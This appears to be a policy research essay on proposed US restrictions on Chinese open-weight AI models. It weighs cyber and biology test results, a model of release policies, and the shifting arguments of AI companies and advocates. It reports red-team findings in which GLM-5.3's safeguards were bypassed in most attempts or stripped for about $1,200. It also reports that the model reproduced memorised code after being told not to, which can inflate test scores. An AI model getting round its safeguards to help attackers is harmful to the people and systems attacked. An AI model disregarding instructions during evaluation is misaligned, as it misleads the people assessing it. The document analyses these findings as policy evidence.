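If open-weight models now pose the dangers the misuse case described, officials could use those dangers to justify restrictions even if they mostly talk about China. In 2024 NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did, and it was unsure about cyberattacks. The evidence on cyberattacks is now much stronger. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, built working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public in April because of its hacking ability. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and mostly concerns closed models.

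NTIA left the choice of thresholds to later officials, so testers have generally compared open models with closed ones of known strength. The most useful comparison is with Mythos Preview, which has an ability that its developer considered too dangerous to offer even through an ordinary API.

### How far open models trailed in July 2026

GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June 2026. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that within ten days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. These discussions show that criminals were interested in the model, but they don't show that it made any attack succeed.

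The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap between open and closed models in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, some of which would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

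The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6.

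A lag in months does not measure how much weaker the open models were. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever measured, so an open model that matched the best model of February was well behind the best model of June. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps. It also thought its set-up slightly underestimated open models, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them.

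Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. A week later, before the weights came out, the British and American testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must try to turn each flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It earns partial credit for reaching earlier stages.

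Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, above GLM-5.2's 24 percent but below the top American models' 76 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so we can infer little about how the model would do against a well-run bank. The testers also based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error.

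This was the public evidence when officials were discussing sanctions and bans in July. The Decoder wrote that the White House's security concerns "could prove valid in time" but that Kimi K3 and similar models still trailed by a wide margin.

### The findings on GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, gave the first public warning about the model. On August 14 the company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

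Z.ai also published scores for GLM-5.3, which the reporters Baptista and Chen compared with its figures for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5 percent against 83.8, but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Mythos 5. In a separate six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

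The ExploitBench figure is not directly comparable with the 32 percent that government testers gave Kimi K3. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company credited each task with every stage the model reached in any of three revisions, which can produce a higher score than averaging the results.

CAISI published its own assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. It estimated that the model trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

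Anthropic's findings followed on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the counts for ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, taken from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic took the change from zero as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, but if the model tried each task only once, that conclusion rests on four successes.

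In a less formal trial that may be more informative, one researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's safeguards offered little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, while the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put the cost at "a few thousand dollars."

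Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and few outsiders could repeat the half of the comparison that relies on its own restricted model. But other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

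AsiaOne reports that in separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers had told it not to. A benchmark that checks only whether the model succeeded could count this recall as skill.

Estimates of the lag still differ. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The House committees wrote in November that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate supports the committees' claim, but Epoch's does not. Both estimates are compatible with Anthropic's narrower finding, because a model can match Mythos Preview at building exploits but be weaker at planning a long attack.

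If the misuse threshold is the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, an open model had reached it or come very close by September 2026. These tests do not show whether an open model had met a stricter threshold, such as reliably breaking into a well-defended network.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within a few days in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source, Chinese-made AI tool for penetration testing (probing a system for weaknesses). A DeepSeek model powered the tool. The committees call the case "an early warning".

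The case involves real victims, whereas the earlier evidence came from laboratories, but the committees' account is second-hand and does not make clear what role open weights played. If the attacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's API, the same attack could have happened with a closed Chinese model. The attacker might also have succeeded with ordinary hacking tools, in which case the model added little.

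The reported choice of a DeepSeek model also fits poorly with the idea that danger begins at the level of GLM-5.3. In July AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro weaker than GLM-5.2, and on the simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. But a full attempt at the network attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the strongest model.

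In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model run code and act on its own. A test of the weights alone could therefore miss part of what made the Korean attacks possible.

### Biology

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That result does not show that the models would give such help. To show that, researchers would have to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups did in a laboratory.

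Models have gained relevant knowledge since 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Good troubleshooting advice could replace some of the practical skill that NTIA thought an attacker would lack. But a model that answers questions better than a biologist may still be unable to guide a beginner through work that requires manual skill.

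These results mostly concern the best models, which are closed. AISI cautions that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities, so the cyber lag is not evidence that open models reached the same level a few months later. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but this does not show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

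OpenAI tested the question more directly before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than those already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this standard shifts as new models are released and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. The evidence on biology therefore does not establish that an open-weight model has crossed a misuse threshold, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

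### How much does an open release add?

An open model released a few months after comparable closed models can add a lot of harm or almost none, depending on what attackers could otherwise use. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, closed models of similar ability were either restricted to vetted organisations or had safeguards that held up in Anthropic's tests. Earlier open models were much weaker at building exploits, so ordinary criminals gained a good deal from the release. Kimi K3 had added less, because it improved on GLM-5.2 but did not produce a complete exploit on ExploitBench. Once GLM-5.3 was public, an equally capable model from any other developer would have added little.

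The lag also gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became public. But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix.

Closing models also takes a tool away from defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop attackers elsewhere from getting similar abilities.

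*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these considerations mathematically and compares four policies: keeping a model behind controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost no safeguards. In the model, if a developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a foreign model.

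Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The probability that it still has none after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. If the model gives the group a useful capability q, an immediate release adds

ΔC = q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

to what the group would otherwise be expected to have at that time. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After six months, a release would add 62 percent of the model's full value for the attackers and 70 percent for the defenders. The defenders gain more because they are slower to find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, might never find one, so they would gain nearly everything.

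The measured lag suggests a different calculation, because anyone can download a new open-weight model as a substitute. Suppose other developers publish an equally good model after five months on average, which makes λ equal to 2.4 for everyone. A release would then add 82 percent of its value after one month but only 9 percent after a year. With a short lag, a single release matters a great deal at first and little later, if other developers keep publishing. If a restriction stopped them all, no substitute would arrive and the delay would last longer.

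The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders act. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place and τ is the length of their head start in years, the chance that they finish before the attackers get a substitute or the public release arrives is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's figures, under which protection takes about five months on average, a five-month head start works 55 percent of the time. If protection takes two years on average, the chance falls to 16 percent.

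To see which assumptions decide the best policy, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first release in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, since they depend on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, controlled access won 32.3 percent of the time, and with narrower ones 7.7 percent. How often it won also varied with individual inputs:

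| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter of the input's range | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible large losses from closed systems | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The amount of opportunistic misuse makes the largest difference to the decision, but the tests of GLM-5.3 do not measure it. They show what GLM-5.3 can do for a competent operator, but not how many unskilled people would use it to cause harm. Hostile states matter less to the decision than the debate in Washington might suggest. If a state already has an equally good model, withholding another one does not weaken it, and the case for control in Commey's model then depends on preventing opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

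### Did the calls for restriction come first?

Most of the proposals against Chinese models came before public evidence that an open model had the dangerous abilities at issue.

| Date | Calls for restriction | Public evidence about cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hawley bill, No Adversarial AI Act, ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon | Open models six to ten months behind for most of the year, by AISI's later account |
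| April 2026 | White House memo on distillation; House committees begin their inquiry | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, a closed model |
| July 2026 | Officials discuss sanctions and bans | Kimi K3 builds no complete exploit on ExploitBench |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's president warns about open weights | Z.ai warns about GLM-5.3 |
| September 2026 | Senior officials still weighing later action | CAISI and Anthropic publish findings on GLM-5.3 |
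| October 2026 | China FIREWALL Act | Irregular and Japan's institute publish further tests |
| November 2026 | House committees publish their report | The committees cite the September findings |

An early call for restrictions was not necessarily unfounded. NTIA had wanted officials to use tests of closed models as advance warning about open ones, and Mythos Preview provided such a warning in April. On June 4, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might soon gain similar abilities and could be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). That forecast was a good reason to want restrictions in July, and GLM-5.3 largely confirmed it within two months.

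OpenAI's president also issued a warning before the government published its findings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the August 17 warning, which linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and came a month before CAISI's assessment. Z.ai had already issued its own warning by then, so OpenAI's at least responded to a specific model.

The forecast cannot explain the 2025 proposals, which covered much less capable Chinese models and did not depend on any test of cyber ability. The House inquiry began five months before the GLM-5.3 findings, and its chairmen say they opened it because they saw a repeat of Huawei and DJI. The findings later gave them another argument for the same concern.

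CAISI and Anthropic published the strongest evidence for restricting an open model because of misuse after the administration had already set aside the harshest options from July, which that evidence might have supported. The administration's August framework left open models alone after release.

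## Who changed their argument, and who joined the debate later?

Outside government, some participants in the debate over restricting open-weight models have changed their reasons, and others have joined with different ones. In 2025 OpenAI made an argument about China that it had not made a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised both misuse and Chinese power since at least early 2025. There is little sign that independent safety researchers adopted the China argument. Many of the companies that joined the debate in July 2026 did so to oppose restrictions.

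### Anthropic

In July 2023, three months before President Biden's executive order, Amodei made the misuse case to a Senate panel. He said the medium-term dangers of AI were the most alarming, including the danger that it might make it easier for malign actors to produce biological weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

Eighteen months later, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei defended limits on chip sales to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Some people thought DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $6 million meant the limits no longer mattered. Amodei replied that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend just as much and train a stronger model, because better models are worth so much to them.

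He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. Smugglers might supply that many, but they could hardly hide the purchase of millions, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought well-enforced controls would determine whether China had such AI or only the United States and its allies did. He feared that if both sides had it, Beijing would direct more talent and money to military uses.

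Amodei did not call for limits on open weights in that essay. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and he wrote that he did not see its researchers as adversaries. He was still concerned about misuse, however. In early February he talked with the podcaster Jordan Schneider about both export controls and DeepSeek's willingness to give out information about bioweapons (Schneider, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*).

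By 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more. In May it argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. In June it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue. That month, according to Quartz (2026), it also told the Senate that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it.

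In his July 27 statement for Anthropic, Amodei said his primary concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. His second concern was misuse and badly aligned models. He wanted chip controls and action against distillation to address the first, and mandatory testing to address the second. He also repeated that he had never sought a ban on open weights.

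He wrote that he had held these positions "consistently for many years". The record supports this back to early 2025 for the two concerns and for chip controls. But on distillation, he went from having no position to calling for a crackdown. He explained that distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls, so the new demand extends his January 2025 argument.

It is unclear from the 2023 testimony whether Amodei's ranking of the dangers is new, because the danger he considered nearest may not have been the one he feared most. Although he denies seeking a ban, he still has a commercial interest, since chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both slow Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

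Amodei also still used the misuse argument against the July letter on open weights, which he declined to sign. The signatories expected broad access to help defenders. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years. He wanted tests before release to settle the matter.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's criterion changed more clearly. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess catastrophic risks before release and reduce any that were high, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access through an API. Cheaper models would be exempt, because they seemed much less likely to be dangerous and the tests could consume a large part of a small budget. For an open release, testers should also modify the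 model as an attacker might. None of these recommendations depended on the developer's nationality.

In the same filing, OpenAI quoted its 2020 explanation for keeping GPT-3 behind an API. It said that selling access helped pay for its research and that the API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI therefore had commercial and safety reasons for keeping models closed long before DeepSeek became a rival.

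On March 13, 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared the risk of building on its models to the risk of using Huawei. OpenAI warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to hand over users' data or to manipulate its models to cause harm. It suggested that security requirements for data centres in friendly countries could include a ban on certain equipment and models made in China.

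Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, could not tell whether OpenAI's proposed ban covered DeepSeek's API, its open models or both. The wording could also mean either all Chinese models or only those that violate privacy and create security risks. On any reading, the country where a model was produced now mattered, though it had not in 2024.

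OpenAI also cited competition with China when it asked for relief from state AI laws, which it said would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. The Internet Governance Project (2025) accused it of dressing protectionism "in democratic garb". The accusation has some merit, because OpenAI would benefit from a ban on a competitor, lighter regulation and free training data.

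OpenAI added the argument about China to its earlier one about misuse. It still asked the government to help companies deal with cyber and weapons risks. Before releasing gpt-oss later in 2025, it tested the model by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks, much as its 2024 filing had recommended.

OpenAI's position in July 2026 was unclear. One executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). On July 23, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter but added its name that weekend. In August, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Brockman publicly warned about open weights.

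The letter that OpenAI signed and Microsoft published never mentions China, so a company could oppose a general ban on open weights and still want limits on Chinese models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, the company had not explained how its framework would work.

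### The lobbying reports

OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to the New York Times investigation that The Decoder summarised. Five of the newspaper's sources described the measures the administration considered, but The Decoder does not say how many described the lobbying. The Times had earlier reported that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

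The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and that they were warning about Chinese open models. Some competitors wanted the reviews to focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable.

OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both had a role. Anthropic declined to comment, though Amodei had already published a denial that he sought a ban on open-weight models. His denial and the reports can both be true, because a company could lobby for sanctions over distillation, or warn officials about Chinese models, without asking for a ban.

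Public documents partly support the reports. OpenAI's 2025 filing asked for a ban on at least some Chinese models, and Anthropic openly sought action against Chinese distillation. There is less evidence that Anthropic privately asked for limits on American use of Chinese weights. Some of the unnamed sources came from industry, where executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta were organising a campaign against restrictions and had reason to present their rivals' lobbying unfavourably. The Times is suing both OpenAI and Microsoft, so the lawsuit gives it no obvious reason to favour either side.

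Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". He thought it was mostly about money and market power. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

### Safety researchers and organisations

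Statements by people who don't sell models are better evidence of whether supporters of the misuse argument switched to the argument about competition with China. But Scott Alexander found that most AI safety organisations stayed neutral in the 2026 dispute, so there are few later statements to compare with their earlier ones.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified alongside Amodei in July 2023, at a Senate hearing on principles for regulating AI (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). In the international safety review that Bengio led in 2026, the concerns about open weights are still that safeguards can be removed and that a release cannot be reversed. Both problems are the same for American and Chinese models.

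*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Russell often jokes that a San Francisco sandwich shop must comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The joke is about regulation in general, so it is only weak evidence of his view on open weights. But his complaint is that American developers face too few rules, which is not a reason to single out Chinese ones.

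CNAS, a national security think tank, changed its emphasis more visibly. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, examined how far open models trailed closed ones and suggested that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap. CNAS also told NTIA that Chinese laboratories had built on Meta's Llama. By 2026 its researchers were warning about the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies and the Chinese military. China had concerned CNAS all along, but the later warnings were about models made in China. Different people wrote the earlier and later statements, and in the meantime the strongest open models had gone from being American to being Chinese.

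The Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, took a stricter position than NTIA. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

Safety concerns unrelated to a model's origin also remained common inside the AI companies. On July 28, 2026, less than two weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to advance beyond human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

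### China as an argument for openness

Defenders of open release have cited competition with China for at least as long as OpenAI has. NTIA made a geopolitical case for openness in 2024. An opinion article in The Hill, published before Trump returned to office, warned that limits on open models could stifle American innovation and speed up the adoption of Chinese technology.

Some defenders of open weights changed their arguments too. In March 2024 the Open Source Initiative stressed transparency, accessibility and responsible innovation in *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024). By July 2026 it was also making a security argument. It wrote that Americans can test Chinese models whose weights they can download, and that restrictions would make those models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else".

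People who change their argument may still be sincere. Few people in 2024 were proposing to restrict Americans' access to Chinese weights, so advocates of open weights had little reason to defend it. Critics of open weights likewise had little reason to warn about dependence on Chinese models before those models were good enough for American companies to want them.

The July 24 letter relied heavily on the argument that the world would judge American leadership by whether the country built an open ecosystem that reached every sector, not by a single frontier model. Its signatories added that open weights lower costs and keep customers from being locked into one provider. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is a higher bar for restrictions than Amodei's, since a test before release can reveal a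 danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

Many of the signatories stood to profit from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, and each new model can create demand for them. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. DoorDash, which House committees had investigated for using Chinese models, also signed, as did Interconnects AI, the business behind Nathan Lambert's newsletter. Forlini doubted the sincerity of nearly everyone involved, though she accepted that some of the concern was genuine.

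Some defenders of open models have reasons other than commercial interest. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, signed the letter. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became the most prominent defender of Chinese models. He told Axios that there was "zero possibility" of China driving American companies out of business, and argued that open models would introduce more people to AI, many of whom would later pay for closed services. Fortune (2026) reported that he also called the fear of backdoors a "misconception", because users can download the models and customise their guardrails. His answer addresses data collection but not harmful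 behaviour hidden in the weights.

#### The startups' letter

Startups organised separately through the newly formed Little Tech Association. On July 22 it sent letters to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The Next Web called this the first time that Silicon Valley's small companies had organised against its giants.

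Their main concern was cost. Many startups build on free Chinese models because they cannot afford as much access to closed American ones. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and send the survivors' money to Anthropic. Doshi has a stake in the outcome, and some startups could switch to American open models, though perhaps at a higher price or lower quality.

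The startups also argued that national leadership required both "world-leading American open-weight models" and continued access to foreign ones, in a passage that HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes. They did not oppose every safeguard. Harry Godfrey, the association's executive director, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer".

### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

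David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He says the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily follow but startups and open-model developers cannot. His dispute with the company goes back to at least October 2025, when he was also arguing that differing state laws could cause America to lose the race with China, according to Fortune (2025).

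Sacks treated Kimi K3 as new evidence for his argument against AI regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he blamed data-centre bans and proposals for government approval of new models, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." Kratsios, who co-chairs the president's technology council with Sacks, instead accused Moonshot, the model's developer, of copying and treated Kimi K3 as a reason to act against the company.

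In August Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. Sacks answered that a regulator would create long queues and handicap America, because China would not adopt the same constraints.

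The exemptions answer only part of the charge, because they would protect a startup that trains small models but not a company that wants to publish a model as good as Anthropic's best. That company would be the kind of open competitor most likely to force Anthropic to lower its prices. But someone worried only about misuse would also put the burden on the most capable models, so the design of the rules does not show the motive behind them.

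Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Supporting a costly rule is some evidence of sincerity, though a rich company may accept a cost that hurts its rivals more. Kahn agrees that large companies can comply more easily, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so AI may have less competition to begin with.

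Sacks's side also has political access. In March 2026 Trump appointed Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen to the council that Sacks co-chairs, ArcaMax reported. All three men's companies signed the July letter. A 2025 BusinessWorld opinion column, *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, had already called China a "useful bogeyman" for the industry. While Sacks was citing Chinese competition to argue against state AI laws, the industry successfully lobbied against a rule on whose chip orders Nvidia would have to fill first.

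### Reasons and interests compared

| Actor | Earlier reason | Later reason | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Misuse, including biological weapons (2023) | Authoritarian power first, misuse second (2026) | Sells closed models; competes with cheaper Chinese ones |
| OpenAI | Catastrophic risk in costly models of any origin (2024) | Chinese state control and security risks (2025); openness within a national framework (2026) | Sells closed models; also publishes open weights |
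| Bengio | Testified on regulating AI in general (2023) | Removable safeguards and weights that nobody can recall (2026) | No model to sell |
| CNAS | Gap between open and closed models; Chinese use of Llama (2024) | Chinese military use; spread of Chinese models in America (2026) | No model to sell |
| Open Source Initiative | Transparency and innovation (2024) | The same, plus Americans' ability to inspect Chinese models (2026) | No model to sell |
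| Signatories of the July 24 letter | No joint position | American leadership, competition and security (2026) | Many sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models |
| Little Tech Association | Did not yet exist | Cost, competition and American leadership (2026) | Members build on cheap open models |
| Sacks | Race with China as a reason against regulation (2025) | The same, with Kimi K3 as evidence (2026) | Invests in technology companies |

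## Do the proposed restrictions fit the reasons given for them?

Some restrictions fit their stated reasons. Chip controls fit the fear of a stronger authoritarian rival, and limits on what government agencies buy fit the fear of compromised software. Testing before release fits the fear of misuse, but only for developers the government can reach. A general ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models fits none of the reasons well. Its most certain effect would be to send customers to American sellers. It would do little about misuse, copying or Chinese military power, and it would reduce dependence and the risk of compromised software only at a high cost.

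### Export controls and the Entity List

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Entity List designations were possible as well as sanctions (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). The Entity List restricts what others may send to a foreign company. Its legal basis is a 2018 law that covers exports, re-exports and transfers to anyone the government has listed (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). An American company therefore needs a licence to sell chips to a listed developer, but the listing by itself does not forbid the company from downloading the developer's model, because it is receiving something rather than sending it. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) calls the idea of export controls on imports "puzzling".

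Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A month later Hugging Face, an American company, ran that model on its own hardware to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Uren reports that GLM-5.2 analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. By October anyone could download the more capable GLM-5.3, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The listing may have made Zhipu's models slower or more expensive to build, but it did not stop Americans from getting them.

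A listing can still discourage companies from using a model. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. If Commerce listed Moonshot, a large American cloud provider with such an agreement would need an export licence to send Moonshot any covered software or technical data. Some providers would probably drop the model to avoid the legal risk. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes Entity List threats as one way to get American companies to abandon Chinese models without a ban.

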